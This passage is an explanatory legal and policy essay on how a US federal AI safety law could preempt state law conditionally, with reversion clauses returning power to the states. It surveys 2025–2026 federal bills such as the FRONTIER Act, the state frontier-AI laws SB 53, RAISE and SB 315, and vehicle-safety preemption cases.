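# Conditional preemption and reversion clauses for a national AI safety law

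## Preemption, its conditions and its reversal

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress and the states can often regulate the same business, and preemption determines whose rule the business must follow. Preemption normally lasts until Congress changes the law. Conditional preemption lasts only while the federal government meets conditions set in the statute. If it stops meeting them, a reversion clause returns the power to regulate to the states.

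Reversion clauses matter for AI because Congress has argued since 2025 over whether to block state AI laws. Supporters of a single national rule do not want developers to face fifty sets of requirements, while defenders of state power do not want to give up existing laws for a federal regime that may be weak. A reversion clause is one possible compromise, under which the single national rule lasts only as long as federal regulators enforce it.

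Congress routinely preempts state and local law. *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority*, a 1992 report by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, lists 439 significant preemption statutes enacted since 1789, 233 of them from 1969 on.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's laws provide. Congress can preempt state law only within its own powers, and it usually regulates business under its power over interstate commerce. When a company argues that federal law preempts a state rule, judges look for what Congress intended, starting with the text of the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express preemption and two implied kinds, field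 and conflict.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it overrides. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", so a state cannot cap an airline's fares.

In field preemption, federal regulation fills a whole subject and leaves no room for state rules, even those that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state cannot write its own radiation standards for a power plant. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the justices accepted that the state's concern was economic rather than about safety.

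In conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law because a company cannot obey both, or because the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. If federal law required a warning label and a state prohibited the same label, the federal requirement would override the prohibition.

A drafter cannot fully control which kinds of preemption a court will find. The Congressional Research Service warns that a statute with an express preemption clause may also preempt by implication, so state laws the clause doesn't list may still be displaced. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". But the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have stopped using it for express clauses.

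Congress may bar state laws in a field only alongside a federal scheme that regulates private parties there, according to a Supreme Court holding cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a historical survey for the Carnegie Endowment. They find that Congress has typically replaced the state law it displaced with a federal rule.

### Floors and ceilings

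Suppose a federal rule requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, and a state law requires the report within 3.

Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter, so a developer doing business in the state has to meet its 3-day deadline. Under ceiling preemption, federal law sets the only rule and states may not be stricter, so the federal deadline of 15 days applies everywhere and the state cannot enforce its 3-day deadline.

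Congress has enacted both floors and ceilings. The Expedited Funds Availability Act of 1987 is a floor much like the one in the invented case. It limits how long banks may take to credit a deposit, and states may require them to do it faster. The Federal Meat Inspection Act is a ceiling, since it forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this wording displaced California slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. An AI developer could likewise meet both the 15-day and the 3-day deadlines by reporting on day two, but a ceiling with that wording would still displace the state law.

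A federal law can limit what states require without limiting how they enforce it. The Court has read two other statutes with the "in addition to" wording as allowing state requirements that match the federal ones, and has let states add their own remedies, such as damages for injured people. A state could then copy the 15-day deadline into its own law and let its courts hear cases about it, but it could not set a different deadline.

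Supporters of floors tend to overlook that the strictest state can end up setting national policy. If one state sets a deadline of 3 days, another 5 days and a third 24 hours, a company with a single product for the whole country may adopt the 24-hour deadline everywhere. Fu and Phillips-Robins list restraining such outlier states among the main reasons Congress has preempted state law in the past. Ceilings prevent this problem, but they also prevent states from trying deadlines that might work better. Reversion matters mostly for ceilings, because states keep the power to be stricter under a floor.

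### Savings clauses, waivers, sunsets and reversion

Few preemption statutes displace everything in sight, and drafters have several tools for limiting them.

A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that a federal statute leaves in place. Some savings clauses protect whole categories of state law. Others keep existing legal remedies available, or provide that complying with the federal standard does not excuse a company from liability under state law. In the incident-reporting case, Congress could displace the state's 3-day deadline and still preserve the right of people harmed by the incident to sue the developer in state court. Congress sets the scope of a savings clause when it enacts the statute, and that scope does not change with how well federal enforcement later goes.

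A waiver is a federal decision to let a state keep or adopt a rule that federal law would otherwise preempt. The best-known is California's for vehicle emissions, which Congress created in 1967 when it preempted the other states' rules on vehicle pollution. Waivers can also cover narrow matters. A 1986 appropriations act dictated where drivers would pay the toll on bridges between Brooklyn and Staten Island, and let the Secretary of Transportation lift the restriction if New York's governor asked.

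A sunset is a fixed date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft AI bill that two House members released in June 2026 would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long for this technology, since ChatGPT had not come out three years before he wrote, and suggests that two might be enough. In a 1988 survey by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, state officials agreed almost unanimously that every preemption statute should have a sunset.

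A sunset clause ends preemption after a fixed period, such as three years, whether the federal agency has done excellent work or none. A reversion clause returns regulatory power to the states when triggered by an event or finding about the federal government's performance. Congress can combine the two, and a cautious legislature might want to, because the sunset would still end preemption if the trigger turned out to be badly written.

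### The four parts of a conditional clause

Someone drafting a clause that makes preemption conditional has four things to write.

The *benchmark* is the measurable standard that federal enforcement must meet for preemption to continue. For example, it might require the agency to review 90 percent of incident reports within 30 days of receipt.

The *decider* is the person or body whose finding sets off the trigger. Some triggers need no decider. If a statute ends preemption when the agency fails to publish a rule by a certain date, anyone can tell whether preemption has ended. A trigger based on the percentage of reports "reviewed" needs a decider, because somebody has to settle what counts as a review.

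The *consequence* is what happens to federal and state power once the trigger is met. Preemption might end for the whole statute or only for the part the agency neglected, in every state or only in those that ask. The drafter must also decide whether displaced state laws revive automatically. Drafters can easily overlook implied preemption. If Congress ends express preemption but leaves the 15-day federal rule in force, a developer can still argue that a 3-day state rule obstructs Congress's goals.

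The *way back* is the route by which preemption resumes. Without one, one bad year at the agency would permanently end the national rule, and companies would be foolish to support the law for the sake of uniformity. If the way back is too easy, states have little reason to pass laws or hire inspectors for a power they may hold for only six months.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had these parts, though it tested the states' conduct and not the federal government's. Its special rules applied to a state or locality only after two named officials had each made a finding. The Attorney General had to determine that the place had used a test or device, such as a literacy test, to keep people from voting because of their race. The director of the Census Bureau had to determine that fewer than half of its voting-age residents had registered by November 1964, or that fewer than half had voted in that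 year's presidential election. A place that met both conditions could not make even a slight change to its election rules without clearance from the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington. To be released from the special rules, it needed a court judgment.

The Voting Rights Act's coverage formula relied on Census Bureau counts, which are about as reliable as benchmarks get. Congress added newer election figures in 1970 and 1975 but left the formula unchanged when it renewed the Act in 1982 and 2006. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula in *Shelby County v. Holder* because it rested on decades-old data. An AI statute would have to deal with a subject that changes much faster than voter turnout.

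### Two meanings of "conditional preemption"

Lawyers already use "conditional preemption" for a different arrangement, in which Congress lets a state choose between regulating to the federal standard and having the federal government regulate in its place. The leading case is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), available in full on Justia.

The case concerned the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, in which Congress set minimum environmental standards for strip mining, such as returning the land to roughly its original contour. A state that wanted to stay in charge of mining on nonfederal land had to submit a program to the Secretary of the Interior showing that it had passed laws implementing the federal standards and had the administrative and technical ability to enforce them. If a state submitted nothing, or failed to enforce a satisfactory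 program, the Secretary ran a federal one there. Under the statute's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, the federal program preempted state mining laws insofar as they interfered with it. The Secretary remained the regulator until a state program won approval.

The Secretary decided whether a state met a set of federal standards and had the capacity to enforce them. If it did not, the federal government took over. Because the state had fallen short, reversing the takeover meant returning control to it.

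Virginia coal producers sued, joined by the state and the town of Wise. They argued that the threat of a takeover coerced the states, in violation of the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that the Act regulated mine operators and did not compel the states to do anything, since a state that declined to take part would leave the whole regulatory burden to the federal government. He added that Congress could have prohibited all state regulation of surface mining, and that allowing the states a role did not make the law suspect. The Court restated the point as a general rule in *New York v. United States* (1992). According to the summary in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, Congress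 may offer states a choice between regulating private activity to federal standards and having federal regulation preempt their law.

States sometimes turn such offers down, or accept them and later change their minds. Idaho handed its air pollution program to the federal Environmental Protection Agency in 1981 and took it back in 1983. New Mexico gave up licensing uranium mills in 1986, mostly because the work cost too much and pulled staff away from other licensing.

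*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026) proposes conditional preemption for AI in this older sense. Federal law would set baselines on matters such as accountability and nondiscrimination, and states that met them could add their own requirements. In writing about AI, "conditional preemption" can therefore refer to conditions on either the states or the federal government.

Under a reversion clause, the federal government holds exclusive power while its enforcement meets the benchmark, and loses that power when enforcement falls short. The states do not have to meet a standard of their own. This arrangement makes it harder to choose who decides whether the benchmark is met. The Interior Secretary could judge Virginia's mining program as an outsider, but a federal AI agency that decided whether federal enforcement was adequate would be judging itself.

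### Why tie preemption to performance

A reversion clause is useful because preemption can outlast the enforcement that justified it. A federal statute continues to preempt state law even if the agency responsible for enforcing it loses half its staff, misses its deadlines and brings no cases.

In the incident-reporting case, suppose a ceiling is in force and the federal office that receives the reports has nobody to read them. Developers learn this and stop reporting. A state with a 3-day law and an attorney general who wants to enforce it can do nothing, because the ceiling still applies. Neither the federal nor the state deadline has any force in practice, though every official involved may be obeying the law. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a critic of the 2026 House draft makes the same complaint about staffing, that without federal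 workers to pursue violations, "it's just words on paper." Hung makes a stronger claim, that without a meaningful federal substitute, "preemption begins to resemble abdication more than regulation."

A reversion clause would also give developers that want to avoid fifty state laws a reason to lobby for the federal agency's budget. Bullock objects to proposals that would block state laws now and leave the federal rules for later, because Congress would then have less political reason to act. Though he is not writing about federal rules that exist but go unenforced, the same reasoning applies to them. Companies that wanted a national rule already have it, and without a reversion clause they lose nothing if enforcement is weak. The strength of the incentive would depend on how much developers mind state law and whether they expect the clause to be triggered.

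Supporters of a single rule can seriously object that reversion would bring back the patchwork of state laws when the federal government is least able to help anyone cope with it. Even Fu and Phillips-Robins, who think most AI regulation can stay with the states for now, describe model development as a national market, with very large up-front costs and products that are much the same everywhere. If uniformity is worth having there, it is still worth having in a year when the federal agency performs badly. Reversion would also make developers keep track of state laws that might apply the next year, so they would bear some of the burden of a patchwork even while the national rule held.

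A less disruptive remedy than reversion is to let states enforce federal rules but not change them. Congress did this when it took up national food labeling around 1990. State leaders feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave consumers unprotected, so Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them. Under a similar AI law, a state attorney general could sue a developer for missing a 15-day deadline, but the state could not impose a 3-day one. This may be enough for someone who worries only that federal officials will not enforce the rules. It does much less for someone who expects the rules themselves to be weak or out of date, because states would still be enforcing those same rules.

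## Federal AI bills and what they do to state law

Since 2025, Congress has considered several proposals to preempt state AI law but has enacted none. Both House texts from mid-2026 repeat the food-labeling compromise, in which states enforce a federal rule they cannot change. No published text ends preemption if federal enforcement is inadequate.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Federal rules in return | What would end preemption |
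|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | None | Ten years passing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it sets up lawsuits and funding pressure | None | Not applicable |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that unduly burden AI, and all state regulation of AI development | A light national standard, for Congress to write | Nothing stated |
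| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Three years passing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Nothing |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unknown | A duty of care and power to block releases | Not reported |
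| Two House outlines, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal rules | A federal minimum | Little need, since states could always be stricter |

### Preemption without a federal rule

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It made exceptions, such as for generally applicable laws, but contained no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that a state would have to pause its AI laws to get a share of new broadband funds. A late deal to cut the pause to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

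In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered onerous and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. Preemption has to come from Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it, so he also told his advisers to draft legislation.

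The White House published its framework for that legislation in March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI and to bar states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that development is interstate and affects national security. States would keep control over zoning and their own purchases of AI, and could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. The framework also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress took that advice, there would be no single agency whose work could be measured under a reversion clause.

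The administration kept this light-touch approach in a second executive order in June 2026. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order gives the government 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and rejects mandatory licensing.

### The three state laws

Meanwhile three states passed laws on the most advanced models, and these are the laws that the 2026 bills mostly concern.

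California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety problems.

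New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature overhauled in early 2026, follows the California model with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed with SB 315, which "closely mirrors" the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

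California's SB 53 also contains a small conditional clause. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does follow it, complies with California's reporting rule too. If the federal standard stops being substantially equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation, and California's rule applies again.

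The clause has all the parts a reversion clause needs: a benchmark, an office that decides whether the federal rule meets it, a consequence, and a way to return to state law. Because the office belongs to the state, no agency judges its own rule. The benchmark covers only what the federal rule requires, so a strict rule that the federal government did not enforce would still qualify. California has partly covered that risk, because a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law, and the state attorney general can sue.

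### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and mostly covered matters such as workforce training and cybersecurity.

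Section 121 would have preempted any state or local law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors said the bill would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 by making their main requirements national law, with state attorneys general sharing in enforcement. They said it would preserve state laws on the use and deployment of AI, common-law claims such as product liability, and general laws on subjects like civil rights and privacy.

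The draft would have weakened two other California laws. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and the draft would have replaced it with reporting by frontier companies only. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have preempted part of it and asked a federal standards agency to write voluntary standards instead. Unlike most of the preemption in the survey by Fu and Phillips-Robins, these provisions would have replaced state rules with voluntary standards or nothing.

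The sponsors said the three-year sunset would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". It would do so only if members feared the return of state laws enough to act before the deadline.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Bullock, who had earlier warned against blocking state laws before federal rules existed, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he judged it harmful on balance as written because its preemption was so sweeping. The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and then introduced a narrower bill.

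### The FRONTIER Act: duties and deadlines

Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The bill defines three categories of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each category also have the duties of the smaller categories. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and receive the reports.

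| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary | Issue rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, on licensing IVOs, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant | 180 days after enactment |
| Under Secretary | Open a confidential channel for incident reports | 180 days after enactment |
| Frontier developer | Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment |
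| Frontier developer | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours to the Under Secretary; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor, register with the Under Secretary | One year after enactment, or 90 days after reaching that size, whichever is later |
| Very large frontier developer | Retain an IVO to assess its safety measures | One year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for clients, or 90 days after reaching that size, whichever is later |
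| IVO | Submit an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every six months |
| Under Secretary | Send Congress an annual report on incidents | From January 1, 2028 |

The incident deadline was 15 days in the June draft. The sponsors moved from California's figure to New York's.

One of the time periods in the table might never begin. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs but no deadline for granting a license. If no qualified organization applies, or the office is slow to grant licenses, the largest developers may never have to retain an IVO. They would still have to undergo the annual audit, but it checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an IVO would assess whether the framework is good enough.

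State attorneys general could "opt in" to receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could then sue developers in their own right for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and for court orders to comply. Two provisions weaken this power. Attorneys general opt in under regulations that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" write, so a developer could argue that without regulations nobody has opted in. The US Attorney General could also halt a state's suit by filing one over the same violations. The state's suit would stay on hold until the federal case ended, however slowly the Justice Department pursued it, and would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits.

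The sponsors had described shared enforcement, in the June version, as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". It partly does that, because a state attorney general could act on a missed 72-hour report even if the federal government did nothing. But the attorney general could not write a missing federal rule or license an IVO.

The FRONTIER Act also authorizes no sum for the new office. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which then had about $15 million. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the registry. Congress could still appropriate money, and other bills might provide it, but the Act is a step back from the June draft for anyone worried about federal rules without federal staff.

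### What section 9 covers

The preemption clause is in section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to three "covered subject areas":

- disclosure by developers about catastrophic risks, including their safety policies, test results and model capabilities;
- audits and assessments of developers by outsiders, where these concern catastrophic risks;
- reports by developers to government about safety or security incidents.

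This is much narrower than the June draft. California's training-data and watermarking laws would probably survive, because neither concerns catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside all three subjects. They matter more now because the sponsors dropped the June draft's federal whistleblower section from the bill.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over. In some cases, however, the bill would block state requirements without imposing federal ones. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework under California law if it had trained a frontier model. Under the bill, it would fall below the $1 billion spending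 threshold and need neither a framework nor an audit, yet section 9 would stop states from requiring disclosure or an audit. The Under Secretary could raise the spending thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could grow, and narrowing it would require a new statute.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. The federal duty covers four kinds of event, including the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model. The preempted subject is broader, covering any safety or security incident "involving an AI model", with the material failure of a safety mitigation listed as an example. If a developer's safeguards failed but none of the four events occurred, the developer would have no federal duty to report the failure, and a state could not require a report either.

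Oddly, the three subjects do not include direct limits on what developers may release. Read literally, section 9 would stop a state from demanding the results of a dangerous-capabilities test but not from banning models that fail one. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the bill's purpose, and might win. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model and bars other federal officials from acting on the same ground, but it does not mention the states.

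Four savings provisions preserve some state authority. States may enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They may regulate people who use or deploy AI, for example through consumer-protection, civil rights, criminal or privacy law, as long as these laws impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. They may protect minors from harm caused by AI, for example with rules on age verification and content that promotes self-harm. They may also decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

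Only the provision on use and deployment limits obligations for developers. A state child-safety law could therefore place duties directly on developers if a court accepted that the law was about harm to minors. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, but section 9 doesn't mention them. Ordinary negligence and product-liability suits should still fit under generally applicable law, though explicit wording would have been better for injured people.

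Like section 9, section 5 of the bill displaces some state law. It makes a licensed IVO immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, so a state could not let its residents sue the IVO for carelessness alone. The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious injury, in which the victim has to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

Section 9 has no sunset and is not conditional on federal performance. It has no delayed start, so it would take effect on enactment, up to 180 days before the main federal rules and a year before the first frameworks. States would remain barred even if the Under Secretary missed those deadlines.

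### Does "new" include the laws already in force?

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a covered subject. The bill does not define "new" or set a date after which an obligation counts as new, so whether SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 survive may depend on how that word is interpreted.

If "new" means adopted after the federal law, all three state laws survive in full and only a fourth state would be barred from adopting its own. A court could support this reading because judges try to give every word some effect, and a drafter who wanted to displace existing laws had no reason to write "new." Even then, there would be a dispute if Congress acted before January 1, 2027, because New York and Illinois would have adopted their laws but developers would not yet have obligations under them.

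If "new" means additional to what federal law requires, the three laws survive only where they match the federal duties. The sponsors plainly intended something like this, since their summary names the three statutes as the clause's targets. The ban on enforcing, as well as adopting, also suggests that they had existing laws in mind, though it would be needed for forbidden laws passed later too. Still, the summary is not part of the statute, and some judges would give it no weight. Others might rely on the presumption against displacing state safety law.

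The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, though the first is closer to its wording. Congress should remove the doubt by adding a date or naming the three laws. Otherwise, developers would spend the first years of the national rule litigating whether those laws still apply. The answer also matters to California's clause on federal reporting standards. If SB 53 survived, the Office of Emergency Services could accept the federal 72-hour deadline in place of the state's 15-day deadline, because the federal one is stricter. If the bill displaced SB 53, there would be no state rule to replace.

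### The Senate draft and the November outlines

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Attention had moved to the Senate, where Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), Gold expected a bill within days. A day later, she reported renewed arguments over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

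The senators had published no text by September 14. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed over who would run the safety tests. If the government ran them, any measure of federal performance would include its testing record.

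Two House outlines from November 19, 2026, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act and a proposal called the SAFE AI Act, took the opposite approach to state law and would make the federal rules a floor. Trahan published only a section-by-section summary that day, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The text will matter because the wording of section 9 differed so much from the July summary. A floor would leave SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 in place wherever they are stricter, so a reversion clause would have little effect. Developers would lose the single rule that led many of them to negotiate.

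The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The argument over one national rule

The sponsors of the July bill wanted one standard "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The argument is strongest for model development, because one state's training rules affect people who never voted for that state's legislators. An essay in Lawfare made this case during the fight over California's SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

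OpenAI takes a similar view but would build the national rule out of the state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company urges other states to align with what California, New York and Illinois have in common, and warns of "chaos at the state level" if they do not. It called this approach "reverse federalism" in its June 2026 blueprint. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

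The existing state laws on frontier safety, though, are fairly uniform. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A developer can satisfy the incident rules of all three states by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois also requires an audit, which is a real extra burden, but the FRONTIER Act would require audits too. Developers have more reason to worry about the next state to pass a law, which does not have to copy the first three.

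Many state officials from both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May 2025, arguing that it would remove protections for residents without replacing them. Seventeen Republican governors later objected too. The argument about lost protections is weaker against a bill that creates federal duties the attorneys general can enforce themselves, but it still applies during the months or years before those duties exist.

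Bullock prefers narrow, gradual preemption, with Congress displacing state law on a subject only as it regulates that subject. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, he calls the July bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, with some flaws still to fix. The bill's Section 9 is narrow, as he wanted, but it is not gradual. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less favorable.

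Hung's proposal would test state laws against a federal baseline, so New York could keep its 72-hour rule or shorten it to 48 hours. This preserves state experiments but gives up most of the uniformity that developers want, and it does not address weak federal enforcement.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that works on AI auditing, came closer to proposing a condition on the federal government when its comment on the July bill asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. State laws would then stay in force between enactment and the first federal rules, and the Commerce Department's industry allies would have a reason to want those rules on time. This condition would not help if the department issued every rule by day 180 and then stopped reading the reports.

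## Car and boat safety: savings clauses and standards not in effect

Since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, state car safety rules in the United States have stayed in force until a federal rule replaced them. The Act put the Secretary of Transportation in charge of federal standards for new vehicles, and the Secretary has delegated that job to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each federal standard displaces only the state standards on its own subject, and only while it is in effect.

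The preemption clause is now in section 30103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, titled "Relationship to other laws." "When a motor vehicle safety standard is in effect," a state may have and enforce its own standard on "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. Suppose NHTSA limits how far a car may travel before it stops but has no standard for door handles. A state could not require a shorter stopping distance, but it could regulate door handles until NHTSA did. A state may also set a higher standard for vehicles it buys for its own use.

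Subsection (e), a savings clause, provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which injured people sue over negligence and defective products. Duke University (2021), in a chart of the Act's preemption provisions, calls this type a compliance savings clause.

Together, the two clauses bar state legislatures from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, but often let juries find a product that meets those standards defective. A legislature cannot require stronger brakes than NHTSA does, for example, but a jury can find that a car with brakes that meet only the federal minimum was badly designed. Four Supreme Court cases, three about vehicles and one about a boat, addressed the limits of this arrangement.

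### When a court suspends the standard

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) arose from two accidents in Georgia. In each, an 18-wheel truck braked suddenly and jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One accident left Ben Myrick paralyzed and brain-damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. Neither truck had antilock brakes, and the manufacturers, Freightliner and Navistar, faced lawsuits on the victims' behalf for negligent design.

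The manufacturers argued that a federal brake standard preempted the suits. Standard 121 originally required a truck to stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet on a dry road, without locking its wheels or leaving a 12-foot lane. In practice, trucks needed antilock brakes to meet it. Several manufacturers and trade associations challenged the standard, and in 1978 a federal appeals court suspended it because NHTSA had failed to consider how often antilock devices broke down in use. NHTSA then exempted trucks from the requirements but left the old wording in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it would be easier to reinstate. Seventeen years later the agency still had not reinstated it.

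Parts of the industry had therefore got rid of the standard, and two manufacturers now wanted its protection. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the preemption clause applies only while a standard is in effect, and that no federal standard on truck stopping distances was in effect, even if one still appeared in the printed regulations. According to the Court's transcript of the argument, the manufacturers' own lawyer conceded that the clause would not have applied if the government had never regulated antilock brakes. His case therefore depended on the standard's history, and the manufacturers argued that the absence of a rule was itself a kind of regulation. Thomas replied that NHTSA had never decided to leave truck brakes unregulated, and that the standard was not in effect because a court had found the agency's evidence too thin.

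The implied preemption argument also failed. Because no federal standard was in effect, the manufacturers faced no federal requirement that conflicted with Georgia law. The suits could not obstruct federal goals for antilock brakes because there were none.

Power over truck brakes went back to the states when the federal standard lapsed, although the statute had no reversion clause. No official had to find that federal regulation had failed, and no state had to apply for anything. NHTSA could have taken the power away again by reinstating the standard. Georgia did not need a new statute, because ordinary negligence law applied. If an AI law used the same wording, a developer that persuaded a court to vacate a federal rule would free the states to write their own.

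*Myrick* was easy in one respect because the federal rule disappeared along with the preemption. If poor enforcement ended preemption but left the federal rule in effect, a developer could still argue that state law obstructs the federal rule, the argument that failed for Freightliner.

### A savings clause that did not save the suit

In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously hurt. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Honda had complied with the federal standard of the time, which let it choose whether to install airbags.

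In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law preempted the suit, even though the savings clause seems to cover it. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the majority opinion.

1. The express preemption clause does not reach common-law suits. If it did, the savings clause would have almost nothing to save.
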